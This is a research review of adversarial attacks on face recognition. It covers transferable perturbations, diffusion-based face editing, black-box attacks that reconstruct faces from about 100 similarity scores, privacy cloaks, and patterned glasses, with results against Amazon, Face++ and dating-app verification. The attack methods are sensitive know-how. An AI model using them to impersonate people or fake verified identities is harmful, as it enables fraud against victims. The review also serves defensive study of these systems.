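Zhong and Deng compared the two kinds of attack on hidden models. They paired each of 100 photos from MS-Celeb-1M, a large celebrity dataset, with each of 100 photos from VGGFace2, giving 10,000 pairs, all of which the models originally classified as showing different people. The attacks altered the first photo of each pair to match the second and could change each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255. The four models had the same architecture, ResNet-50, but different training data. Each served in turn as the surrogate, with the other three as targets.

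The researchers set each target's threshold to give a false accept rate of 0.001. They measured this rate on only 3,000 pairs of different people, so each threshold is based on about three false accepts, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

The label attack had to target the training identities that the surrogate model predicted from the victims' photos, as stand-ins for the victims. The feature attacks were the feature iterative method and a one-step version of it. The table shows the share of pairs that matched on the target model.

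| Surrogate's training data | Target's training data | Iterative label attack | One-step feature attack | Iterative feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | WebFace | 31.92% | 23.60% | 65.95% |
| VGGFace2 | MS-Celeb-1M | 16.01% | 15.18% | 32.24% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | WebFace | 15.20% | 14.05% | 36.43% |
| IMDb-Face | WebFace | 4.03% | 15.76% | 30.90% |
| WebFace | VGGFace2 | 1.25% | 7.47% | 7.29% |
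| WebFace | MS-Celeb-1M | 1.17% | 6.11% | 4.95% |
| Average of all 12 combinations | | 11.2% | 13.1% | 27.8% |

The iterative feature attack beat the iterative label attack in all twelve combinations. Both attacks had the same budget and ran all 13 steps even if they succeeded earlier, so early stopping, which explained most of the gap in the SGADV experiment, cannot explain this one.

Attacking features does not always transfer better than attacking labels, though. The one-step feature attack did worse than the iterative label attack in all six combinations where the surrogate had trained on VGGFace2 or MS-Celeb-1M. From VGGFace2 to WebFace, for example, the feature attack reached 23.60% and the label attack 31.92%. In the other six combinations, the one-step feature attack did several times better.

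The stand-in labels may explain this pattern. The victims' photos came from VGGFace2, so a surrogate trained on that dataset may have had a class for each victim and predicted it correctly. MS-Celeb-1M, another large collection of celebrities, probably includes many of the same people. If so, the label attack did best when it had the right label, but even then the iterative feature attack succeeded about twice as often. This is a conjecture, because Zhong and Deng do not report how many victims were in each training set.

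The iterative feature attack succeeded in 65.95% of cases from VGGFace2 to WebFace but only 7.29% in the other direction. Similarity between the models is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain transfer. Some networks are also better surrogates or easier targets than others.

### Making the perturbation less specific to the surrogate

The attacker wants to follow the part of the surrogate's gradient that other networks share. As a simple model, suppose that surrogate $k$ has the gradient

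$$g_k=s+r_k,$$

where $s$ is common to all face recognition networks and $r_k$ is peculiar to one of them. Averaging the gradients of $K$ surrogates leaves $s$ unchanged. If the peculiar parts are independent and equally large, it shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$.

Suppose that at each pixel the peculiar part follows a Gaussian distribution and is typically four times as large as the shared part. The gradient of one surrogate then has the same sign as the shared part at about 60% of pixels, rising to 69% with four surrogates and 84% with sixteen. The gain in practice will be smaller, because the peculiar parts of real networks trained on similar photos are related.

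An ensemble attack does this averaging directly. The other common methods try to get some of the same benefit from a single network.

The attack varies its inputs by randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the photo before each gradient calculation. A perturbation that fools the surrogate only when the corner of an eye is in an exact position will then fail on many steps, so the attack favours changes that still work after small shifts. Zhong and Deng also tried adding random noise to the photo, but it made little difference.

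Momentum averages over time. The attacker keeps a running total of the gradients,

$$G_{n+1}=\mu\,G_n+\frac{\nabla_{x_n}J}{\|\nabla_{x_n}J\|},$$

and takes each step along the sign of $G_{n+1}$. Zhong and Deng set $\mu=1$, so every earlier gradient counts equally. If the gradient at some pixel keeps changing sign, its contributions mostly cancel. If it keeps pointing the same way, one contrary step does not reverse it. This steadies the search and helps it get past poor solutions that suit only the surrogate.

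Dropout was Zhong and Deng's own addition, in a method they call DFANet (dropout face attacking network). At each step, DFANet switches off a random selection of the outputs of the surrogate's convolutional layers, which are the layers that detect local patterns. If $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$, the method replaces it with

$$o_i' = M_i\times o_i,$$

where $M_i$ is a mask of zeros and ones, multiplied entry by entry. For ResNet-50 they dropped about 10% of the outputs. (Their formula for the mask, taken literally, would keep only 10%, but the rest of the paper makes the meaning clear.) Each new mask produces a slightly different network, so 1,500 steps give something like an ensemble of 1,500 related surrogates. The drop rate needs care. If it is too low, the networks are nearly identical, and if it is too high, they no longer recognise faces and their gradients become useless.

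The table gives the results for an easy combination and for the hardest one in that experiment.

| Attack | From VGGFace2 to WebFace | From WebFace to MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Feature iterative method | 65.95% | 4.95% |
| With momentum | 66.57% | 14.52% |
| With momentum and varied inputs | 91.86% | 50.22% |
| With dropout | 91.91% | 25.82% |
| With dropout and momentum | 96.08% | 58.85% |
| With all three | 96.76% | 64.00% |

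Dropout helped the basic attack a lot but helped less when the attack already used momentum and varied inputs, perhaps because the methods remove some of the same quirks. The basic attack hardly improved when Zhong and Deng ran it for up to 1,500 steps, so extra steps alone do not explain the gains.

During the basic attack, the distance between the two embeddings fell steadily on the surrogate, but a large gap remained between the surrogate and the targets, a sign of overfitting to the surrogate. Dropout and varied inputs made the attack worse on the surrogate and better on the targets. With all three additions, the gap nearly disappeared.

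Attacks still transferred better between similar architectures. With all three additions, attacks made on ResNet-50 matched on SENet-50, a close relative, in 99.68% of cases. Attacks made on MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, matched on Inception-ResNet in 64.80% of cases, up from 4.19% for the basic attack.

### Commercial services in 2020

Zhong and Deng next attacked Face++, a commercial service whose network they could not see. For each comparison, the service returned a similarity score and its own thresholds for three false accept rates. As surrogates, they used three ResNet-50 networks trained on the same photos with different losses, and their attack combined these networks with momentum, varied inputs and dropout.

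| Surrogates' training data | FAR of 1 in 1,000 | FAR of 1 in 10,000 | FAR of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 83.80% | 69.80% | 56.70% |
| VGGFace2 | 88.30% | 80.50% | 71.29% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 88.40% | 81.69% | 73.70% |

Making the threshold a hundred times stricter reduced the success rate by only 15 to 27 percentage points. Better training data helped most at the strictest threshold, where the embedding had to be closest to the victim's. Adding dropout to the ensemble raised the success rate by 2 to 5 points.

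Zhong and Deng then built a public test set called TALFW (Transferable Adversarial Labeled Faces in the Wild). The original LFW test has 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 3,000 of different people. They altered 4,069 of its photos so that same-person pairs would match less closely and different-person pairs more closely. They computed the changes on aligned faces with their private models and mapped the changes back onto the full photos, so that each system could do its own face detection and cropping.

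| System | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet-100 | 99.82% | 63.45% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 99.35% | 50.77% |
| SphereFace | 99.27% | 62.47% |
| Amazon | 99.47% | 69.28% |
| Microsoft | 98.12% | 70.93% |
| Baidu | 97.72% | 72.07% |
| Face++ | 96.95% | 73.90% |
| The four services combined | 99.65% | 72.33% |

Guessing would be 50% accurate, so Amazon's service at the time lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing, and ArcFace with ResNet-100 lost about 73%. Systems that were more accurate on ordinary photos were no more resistant to the attack. Among the four services, the order reversed, with Amazon the most accurate on LFW and the least accurate on TALFW, but four services are too few to establish a pattern.

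Combining the four services improved accuracy on ordinary photos but not on the altered ones, where Face++ alone was more accurate than the combination. This is probably because the services made different mistakes on ordinary photos, which a combination can correct, while the perturbations tended to cause similar mistakes in all four. A customer who buys a second service as a safety check may therefore get less protection than they would expect from the error rates on ordinary photos.

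Accuracy on TALFW differs from an attack success rate. Testers who use LFW normally choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on other pairs from the same test. Then even a perfect attack could not push accuracy far below 50%, because a threshold that accepts every pair is right half the time. An operator who had fixed the threshold on ordinary photos could see lower accuracy. The TALFW results also mix impersonation with dodging, so they do not measure the chance of being accepted as someone else.

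### Newer attacks

Zhou, Yin and colleagues introduced an attack called diverse parameters augmentation (DPA) in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, presented at CVPR 2025. (A 2022 paper on a different attack has the same main title.) DPA builds its ensemble by training more surrogates. Developers who release a face recognition network usually leave out the final layer used in training, so the researchers added a new one with random weights and trained the whole network for 35 passes through a public dataset. They also trained a copy from entirely random weights. Snapshots from both runs and the released network gave about 17 surrogates.

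DPA also makes each surrogate harder to fool. While computing the perturbation, it adds small changes to the surrogate's internal features that counteract the attack. Because the perturbation has to overcome these changes, it should be more likely to fool an unknown target.

The researchers used the same perturbation limit (10 levels) and false accept rate (0.001) as Zhong and Deng, but set the thresholds on all of LFW, which contains about 87 million possible pairs. In the main test, the surrogate was MobileFace, a compact network, and the targets were FaceNet and two deeper networks, IR152 and IRSE50.

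| Attack from MobileFace | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature iterative method | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| DFANet | 7.0% | 86.4% | 11.9% |
| DPA with three surrogates | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% |
| DPA with all surrogates | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| DPA with all surrogates and added resistance | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

The gains are large, and the rows for DPA show that both the number of surrogates and the added resistance contributed. DFANet's results were weak, but the researchers ran it without varied inputs or momentum and for at most 200 steps, while Zhong and Deng had used 1,500. DPA also requires much more computation because it involves training extra networks. The researchers did not compare it with an ensemble of the same number of separately trained models, so it is unclear how much the snapshots themselves matter.

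The choice of surrogate remained important. With FaceNet as the surrogate, DPA's success rates against the other three networks were only 42.6% to 65.0%.

Other recent attacks don't limit how much each pixel can change, and use an image generator to redraw parts of the face. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images by removing noise, guided by a text description. For each pair of attacker and victim, it trains a small add-on to the generator for 65 steps, which takes about a minute and a half on a data-centre GPU. A mask mostly confines the edits to the face, and a description of the victim's features guides the last part of the process.

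The loss is computed mainly from embeddings, so this is still a feature-space attack. One term penalises the face until its similarity to the victim exceeds the threshold by a margin on every surrogate. Another rewards movement in the direction from the attacker's embedding to the victim's, and a third penalises any remaining similarity to the attacker.

Each of four networks served in turn as the hidden target, with the other three as surrogates. On 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets, the attack's average success rate was 85.90%. The rate was 88.80% to 96.20% on IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace, but only 63.40% on FaceNet. FaceNet was also the hardest target for nearly all the earlier attacks compared, which suggests its features differ more from those of the other three.

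These figures are not directly comparable with DPA's. Ahmadieh and Karimian set the false accept rate at 0.01, ten times the rate used for DPA. Even unaltered photos matched the chosen victim in 4.31% of cases on average, and in 13.60% on one combination of network and dataset. Each dataset had only five victims, so one or two people with many lookalikes could have raised these rates.

They also sent images for 100 pairs from each dataset to Face++, but they report similarity scores rather than a success rate at a threshold. Zhong and Deng's 2020 results are still the clearer evidence about that service.

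Whether the changes are small depends on the measure. The altered images score 0.981 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the average change to the pixels, is 28.18 decibels, or a typical change of about 10 brightness levels. An attack limited to 10 levels would reach that average only by changing every value by the full 10. Since the edits are mostly confined to the face, the typical change there must be larger than the average for the whole image.

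They are also a different kind of change, which Ahmadieh and Karimian describe as altering the jawline, eye shape and skin texture to match the victim. The result looks natural but may look more like the victim. Image statistics cannot show whether a person would still recognise the attacker. This matters at a border gate with a human officer, but much less in an unattended system.

### When the hidden system crops the photo differently

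Many transfer experiments feed aligned faces straight into the target network. A real system starts from a whole photo, and its face detector may draw a different box around the face than the attacker assumed. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* by using the same ArcFace network for the attack and the target and changing only the preprocessing.

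The study ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 photos of 300 celebrities. One was LowKey, a privacy tool that pushes a photo's embedding away from the original's. The table shows how often photos altered by LowKey escaped a match, for five of the study's seven detectors.

| Detector used in the attack | Target uses MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | Centerface | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
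| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% | 48% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 53% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 93% | 100% |

Changing only the detector could reduce the success rate from 100% to 22%. The match threshold accepted one stranger in twenty. A stricter threshold, such as a bank's, would probably have given higher success rates because it makes dodging easier. The shift in the embeddings was clear regardless of the threshold. For LowKey photos made with the MTCNN detector, the cosine similarity to the original was -0.58 when the target also used MTCNN and 0.56 when it used Dlib.

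For attacks made with Centerface, the one case analysed, the overlap between two detectors' boxes explained only about 15% of the variation, so differences in the crop may not be the main cause. The method of resizing the image usually made little difference.

An attack can lose some of its effect even when the attacker guesses the detector correctly, because the perturbation itself can shift the box that the detector draws. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the altered photos, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by about 93%, and the similarity for LowKey rose from -0.58 to -0.30.

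Averaging the loss over five detectors and four ways of resizing improved the attacks. LowKey's success rate when transferred from MTCNN to OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. However, the five detectors came from the same software library as the ones tested, so the attack had often been optimized on the target's own detector. A company's private detector would be a harder test.

The study reports an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, which corresponds to typical changes of about 60 brightness levels. This contradicts its stated limits of 8 and 12. If the limits were not enforced, the attacks were much stronger than described. Comparisons between detectors should be less affected, since each attack used the same settings throughout.

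Differences in preprocessing do not always stop an attack. In Zhong and Deng's tests, commercial services did their own face detection and cropping, and the altered photos still often fooled them.

### Does transfer last when the target is replaced?

Privacy tools provide the best evidence. Fawkes, released in 2020, and LowKey, released in 2021, alter, or "cloak", photos before people post them online. They are designed for cases where a company collects the photos and uses them as templates. If the cloak works, the stored embeddings are in the wrong part of feature space, so a later, unaltered photo of the person from a security camera will not match them. Fawkes's developers promised strong protection against unauthorised models, and people had downloaded the tool more than 500,000 times by April 2021.

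Both tools compute their perturbations on surrogate models, so the perturbations must also work on whatever network the company uses. They must work on later networks too, because the company can keep the photos and replace its network. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this defeats the whole approach. The user chooses a perturbation once, and it must work against every future model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. The company can choose its model after it has the photos, and it needs only one that resists the perturbation.

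One test of the argument used photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one person cloaked all of their online photos, and a system then tried to identify that person's unaltered photos by finding the nearest stored embedding. With an older network trained on WebFace, the error rate was 8% without cloaking and 55% to 77% with it.

Newer networks removed much of the protection:

- The original Fawkes worked well only against the WebFace network, which it had used as its surrogate.
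- An update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate and transferred to several established networks. It failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier.
- LowKey did transfer to MagFace, but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces.

Updating the cloak did not restore protection, because the old photos were enough to identify a person. When someone had cloaked half of their photos with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the error rate on the new version's own surrogate was only 6%. A single uncloaked photo also greatly reduced the protection, and most people already have some online.

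A company that knows about the tools can defeat them without waiting for better networks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran public photos through Fawkes and LowKey, then trained the WebFace network to recognise people from both the cloaked and the original versions. Cloaked users were then no harder to identify than anyone else. A separate detector recognised cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could also discard them or single out the people who used the tools. A tool that gave each user a different secret kind of perturbation might resist this training, but the researchers considered how to design one an open problem, and it would still be vulnerable to future networks.

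The evidence that time itself weakens transfer is less clear. LowKey worked against the newer MagFace, so a later release date alone does not prevent transfer. CLIP differed from the surrogates in architecture, training data and training method, and any of these might explain why the attack was less effective against it. To study a longer period, the researchers made adversarial examples for ordinary image classifiers available in 2015 and tested them on later ones. The attack transferred well to other classifiers of the time but was almost useless against the more recent models. Perturbations seem to lose their effect as networks change, and a company that only retrained the same design on similar photos might gain little protection.

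A company may also be able to clean the photos with a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind Adv-TGD. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) notes that these models can remove adversarial noise from a face while keeping the picture realistic. According to the paper, an earlier protection method ignores this effect, which can remove the protection while the method is still generating the image.

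Some newer cloaks still work after simpler cleaning. *AEGIS* (2025) protects three-dimensional face avatars and tests them under 49 transformations, including compression, blurring, denoising and networks that restore damaged faces. After these transformations, recognition succeeded for only 0.44% of the strongly protected avatars on average. For a version that changes the appearance less, it succeeded for 4.83% on average and 15.0% after the most aggressive combination of cleaning steps. These tests changed only the image, so they do not answer the objection that a company could apply future recognition networks to avatars it had saved years before.

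An impersonator at a login screen has an advantage over someone who posts a cloaked photo, because the company has to choose its network first and the attacker can then make a new perturbation with up-to-date surrogates for each attempt. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also note that moving second favours whoever alters the photo at the time of recognition. Replacing the network could make an old adversarial photo useless, but DPA's results suggest that an attacker with several good surrogates would have a fair chance of making a new one.

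## Can an attacker succeed using only the system's replies?

Some systems reply to each comparison with a similarity score, while others only accept or reject. Scores are much more useful to an attacker. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim and colleagues used 100 scores per target to generate faces that Amazon's service matched to 92.8% of the target photos, at the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Attackers who target a chosen victim and receive only decisions have needed thousands of queries. The most efficient score-based attacks also use a surrogate network, so they don't rely on replies alone.

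### What one reply reveals

Let $y$ be the hidden template, a unit vector of 512 numbers, and let $x$ be the target network's embedding of a face that the attacker submits, called a probe. If the system returns the cosine similarity

$$s = x^\top y = x_1y_1+\dots+x_{512}y_{512},$$

each score is one linear equation in 512 unknowns. An attacker who knew the embedding of every probe could recover the template exactly from 512 suitable scores. In practice the attacker knows only a surrogate's embeddings, and commercial services convert the similarity into a confidence score.

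A decision shows only whether $s$ reaches the threshold, so it carries at most one bit of information and usually far less. If the false accept rate is one in a thousand, the system rejects nearly every stranger's face, and the average reply carries about 0.01 bits.

Decisions become informative near the threshold. Suppose the attacker has one image that the system accepts and one that it rejects. They can test a blend halfway between the two, then keep halving the interval that contains the boundary. Ten queries locate the crossing point to about a thousandth of the original interval. The similarity there equals the threshold, which gives the attacker another linear equation. Once the attacker has an accepted image, an attack using decisions therefore needs roughly ten times as many queries as one using scores. The system will usually accept a photo of the victim. Finding an accepted image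 among strangers' faces would take about a million attempts at a false accept rate of one in a million.

### Searching with decisions

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes an impersonation attack that starts from a photo of the victim and gradually turns it into the attacker's photo. At each step, the attack adds random noise and a small pull towards the attacker's photo, then queries the system. It keeps the new image if the system still accepts it and it is closer to the attacker's photo. The pull is necessary because a random direction among 37,632 pixel values is almost at right angles to the one the attacker needs, so noise alone would hardly ever help.

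The program saves queries by generating the noise on a coarser grid and then enlarging it. It also changes only a twentieth of the grid's values at a time, favouring those that changed most in earlier successful steps.

Every attack succeeds because the search never leaves the accepted region, so the useful measure is how much the final image differs from the attacker's photo. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference in brightness levels for 500 impersonation pairs on ArcFace, alongside results for an earlier method that walks randomly along the decision boundary.

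| Queries | Evolutionary attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 36 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The attack was less effective on a commercial service from Tencent. After up to 10,000 queries, the typical change was still about 13 levels, compared with 1.6 on ArcFace. This test used only ten pairs of photos. The service returned scores, but the researchers used only whether each score exceeded 90 out of 100.

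Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, the search stops at the edge of the match region, so the resulting image may not match a different photo of the victim.

*RAF* (Kasichainula, Mansourifar and Shi, 2022) used far fewer queries for an easier task. Its program finds 68 landmarks on a face and applies preset distortions, such as a smile, raised eyebrows or a stretched nose, until the system returns a wrong name or no name. The main tests allowed fewer than four queries per face.

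The study reports that stretching the nose in 101 celebrity photos from the web produced 68 dodging results and 26 impersonations on Amazon's service. It is unclear how many distorted images these counts cover, so they do not give a success rate. Any wrong name counted as impersonation, which is much easier than matching a chosen victim. The counts also look unreliable because five of the nine dodging counts for Amazon's service are identical to the corresponding impersonation counts, which suggests a copying error. RAF shows that a few visible distortions can sometimes cause errors in a commercial service, but it does not establish how often this happens.

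### Calculating a face from 100 scores

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, replaced the search with a calculation. It builds on Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, which had already reconstructed faces from a fixed set of queries. The newer attack has four stages:

1. The attacker chooses an attribute, such as male, and collects a surrogate network's embeddings of many men's faces. Principal component analysis finds the 100 directions that best describe how these embeddings vary. An inverse model, a network that generates a face from an embedding, turns each direction into a probe face.
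2. The attacker asks the target system to compare the probes with each other and stores the similarities in a matrix $R$.
3. The attacker obtains the target's similarity to each probe, giving a list of 100 numbers, $s$.
4. The attacker calculates weights $w=R^{-1}s$, combines the surrogate's embeddings of the probes using these weights, and generates a face from the result.

The weights describe the mixture of probes that would produce the same 100 scores as the target. Multiplying by $R^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between the probes, so that shared features aren't counted more than once.

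A three-dimensional example shows how an attacker can match a target without fully recovering its embedding. Suppose two probes point along the first two axes, and the target's similarities to them are 0.6 and 0.5. The target's embedding is then $(0.6, 0.5, z)$, where $z$ is either 0.62 or −0.62. The attacker can't tell which, so they set $z$ to zero and rescale the vector to unit length. The result is about 39 degrees from the target in either case, close enough to match at a threshold of 60 degrees.

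In general, $k$ probes reveal the part of the template that lies in a $k$-dimensional slice of the $d$-dimensional space. For a randomly placed template, Kim and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta]=\frac{k}{d},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the template and the closest unit vector in the slice. With 100 probes and 512 dimensions, the typical angle is about 64 degrees. The researchers put the threshold of many systems at 70 degrees or less, and reaching 70 takes only about 60 probes. Real faces do not fill the space evenly, so well-chosen probes do better than this.

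The attacker can fix all the queries in advance because none of the probes depends on the target or on an earlier reply. In a search, the attacker has to wait for each reply before choosing the next image. The count of 100 queries excludes the 4,950 comparisons between the 100 probe faces. The attacker needs those only once per target system, and they do not involve the victim.

The method also assumes that the same weights describe the same person on different networks. Kim and colleagues offer this as a conjecture supported by experiments. *Breaking High Confidence* calls the assumption "somewhat exotic" and gives another justification, in which $R$ corrects for how the target network stretches distances relative to the surrogate.

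### A match that looks like someone else

The attack generates a synthetic face with the chosen attribute, so a man's face can match a female target. Unlike most of the attacks in earlier sections, it has no starting picture and no perturbation budget. Kim and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the system declared a match and an automatic classifier found the chosen attribute, which the target's own photo lacked.

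On an open network called ViT-KPRPE, the attack succeeded for 74% to 99.9% of LFW photos, depending on the attribute. To measure what the scores contributed, the researchers also generated faces without querying the target. For male faces matched to women in FairFace, a demographically balanced dataset, using the scores raised the success rate from 67% to 98%. The match threshold was lenient, at an angle of about 77 degrees.

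Amazon's service gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement.

| Target photos | Generated faces | No queries, threshold 80 | 100 scores, threshold 80 | No queries, threshold 99 | 100 scores, threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Male | 47.96% | 91.45% | 7.06% | 5.95% |
| LFW | Female | 23.80% | 86.46% | 2.33% | 4.51% |
| FairFace | Male | 0.01% | 93.87% | 0% | 13.70% |
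| FairFace | Female | 0% | 91.00% | 0% | 12.33% |

The scores helped the attack greatly at the default threshold, but it usually failed at the strict one. The near-zero FairFace results without queries should be read with caution, because the paper says those attacks were "not performed at all except for one case", which probably means they did not succeed.

Querying the system for scores did not always help the attack. On Tencent's service, at the more lenient of the two thresholds tested, faces generated as white matched 92% of LFW targets without queries but only 82% with them. This may be because the researchers used a fitted curve to convert confidence scores back into similarities, and errors in that curve would distort the result.

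Kim and colleagues also tried the attack on dating apps, including Bumble and Badoo. They generated faces from their own selfies and used them as profile photos. In live checks, the apps matched the researchers' real faces to the fake photos and awarded verification badges. An attacker could use this method to create a verified false profile, but Kim and colleagues do not report how many attempts it took. Entering a victim's account is a different task, because the attacker would have to present the synthetic face.

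### Reaching the strict threshold

*Breaking High Confidence* traces the failures at strict thresholds to three errors. The surrogate and target give different similarity scores, 100 probes capture only part of the template, and the generated face's embedding does not exactly match the intended one. On ViT-KPRPE, the 2024 method reached an average similarity of only 0.33. Using the surrogate as the target removed the first error and raised the average to 0.46. A perfect inverse model would have raised it to 0.53, and better probes would have raised it to 0.64.

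The 2026 attack uses the correction matrix, probes that capture more of the variation among faces, and a better inverse model. It does not require the generated face to have a particular gender or race. On Amazon's service at threshold 99, the researchers' reproduction of the 2024 attack matched 0.33% of LFW targets. The correction matrix and better probes raised this to 56.1%, and the new inverse model raised it to 92.8%. On three open networks, success rates ranged from 33% to 89% at an estimated false match rate of one in a million. ViT-KPRPE was the hardest to attack, probably because it differed most from the surrogate.

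The studies measure success in different ways, so the last column of this table is not a ranking.

| Study | Reply used | Queries per target | Visible result | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Accept or reject | 10,000 | Attacker's photo, changed by about 1.6 levels | Guaranteed by the method on ArcFace |
| Kasichainula and colleagues | Name and confidence | Fewer than 4 in the main tests | Same face with a visible distortion | Counts only |
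| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Score | 100 | Synthetic person of a chosen gender | 86–94% at Amazon's default threshold, 5–14% at 99 |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | Score | 100 | Synthetic person | 92.8% at Amazon's threshold of 99 |

### Hiding scores, rounding them and limiting queries

Hiding scores would block both of the 100-query attacks as published. It would make a search that uses only accept-or-reject decisions much slower, but would not stop it. Kim and colleagues object that returning only decisions may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. That seems a weak reason to return precise scores, since an operator can explain a rejection without giving a number. *Breaking High Confidence* raises the stronger objection that employees and app developers may still see the raw scores.

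Neither study reports a test of rounding, but the 2026 study's fitted curve for Amazon's service allows a rough estimate. On this curve, any similarity below about 0.04 gives a confidence under 0.5, which would round to zero. To reach a combined similarity of 0.64, 100 perpendicular probes need typical individual similarities of only about 0.06, some positive and some negative. Rounding to whole numbers would therefore turn more than half of the replies into zeros. However, an attacker could choose probes that resemble the target more closely. Rounding would remove little information in the middle of the curve, where one point of confidence corresponds to a similarity difference of less than 0.002.

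Random noise has a similar weakness, because an attacker may be able to average it out over repeated queries. Kim and colleagues suggest adding noise but acknowledge that it could make the system less accurate for ordinary users.

The evidence on query limits is better. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) reconstructs recognisable faces from similarity scores alone, but *Breaking High Confidence* lists that method's budget as 20,000 queries. When the 2026 study limited this method and two other iterative attacks to 100 queries, they succeeded only about 1% of the time, even at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

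Stopping the fixed-query attack requires a much tighter limit on queries. On Amazon's service, its success rate approached 100% with 60 queries at thresholds of 80 and 90. At a threshold of 99, it stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose sharply. Locking a login page after five failures would stop the attack, but a limit of 100 comparisons a day would not. Price is no obstacle either. By the study's estimate, Amazon's fees are about 20 cents for the first target and 10 cents for each one after that.

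Suspicious queries are also harder to detect, because the fixed probes are 100 different faces rather than many versions of one image. A service could block a known set of probes, but an attacker could generate another.

A limit on login attempts also fails if the attacker can query the same recognition engine elsewhere. An attacker with a photo of the victim can compare it with the probes through their own account with the engine's supplier, then use the finished face on another business's app. In the dating-app test, the researchers probed through Amazon's service, so the apps received only the finished profile photo and a genuine live face.

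## Do the perturbations survive printing, cameras and liveness checks?

Most of the attacks described so far bypass the camera and give the system an image file. Perturbations can survive being photographed, but only if they are much larger and plainly visible, such as patterned glasses or face paint. In trials with real people, these visible perturbations have often stopped a system from recognising the wearer. There is much less evidence that they can make a current system accept the wearer as somebody else.

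### Between the file and the camera

Printing alone can destroy a faint perturbation. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues found that their digital attacks changed pixel values on the face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels, but printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. In a live presentation, lighting also shifts the colours, the pattern bends as the head turns, the camera adds noise and blur, and the face detector may crop the picture in a way the attacker didn't expect.

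Researchers deal with this by looking for one pattern that works on average over many simulated photos, an approach they call expectation over transformation. For dodging in feature space, the problem is

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\cos\big(f(g(x,p)),\ f(x_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is an ordinary photo of the attacker, and $g(x,p)$ is a simulated photo of the attacker wearing the pattern, with random changes in properties such as position and brightness. The method helps only to the extent that the simulated changes resemble the real ones.

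### A small area instead of a faint change

Since faint changes get lost, physical attacks usually make a large change to a small part of the image. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework by Tong, Chen and colleagues for testing face recognition systems, sets different limits for digital and simulated physical attacks. Its ordinary digital attack can change every pixel value by up to 8 levels. Its simulated glasses, stickers and face masks can change values by up to the full 255 levels, but only in the area the object covers.

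The second limit is not really smaller. The glasses in the 2016 study covered about 6.5% of the image. A pixel value can't always move by 255 levels, because a bright pixel has little room to get brighter. If the starting values are spread evenly, the average room in a random direction is half the range. Averaged over the whole image, the largest change is then

$$0.065\times 127.5\approx 8.3\ \text{levels},$$

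about the same as changing every value by 8. If an output responds linearly and equally strongly to every pixel, the glasses can therefore move it about as far as the digital attack can. Measured by the $L_2$ norm, the change from the glasses is nearly five times as large.

In physical attacks, "small" therefore refers to the area the perturbation covers, and what matters in practice is whether anyone will find the object suspicious. A border officer can ask a traveller to take off their glasses, but nobody is there to ask at an unattended camera.

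### Patterned glasses

Sharif and colleagues tested their glasses on two classifiers built from VGG Face, one for 10 people and one for 143. Three of the researchers wore the glasses, and both classifiers had learned to recognise their faces. The three stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The attack was white-box and its objective was a class label.

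All three researchers dodged recognition by both classifiers in 80% to 100% of photos. The smaller classifier had recognized one of them in every photo until he wore larger frames. The researchers suspect that it associated glasses with him, because he was the only researcher wearing glasses in its training photos.

For impersonation, each wearer had one randomly chosen target per classifier. The last column counts only photos in which the target's probability also exceeded a threshold, 0.85 for the smaller classifier and 0.90 for the larger one.

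| Classifier | Wearer | Target | Classified as the target | Also above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
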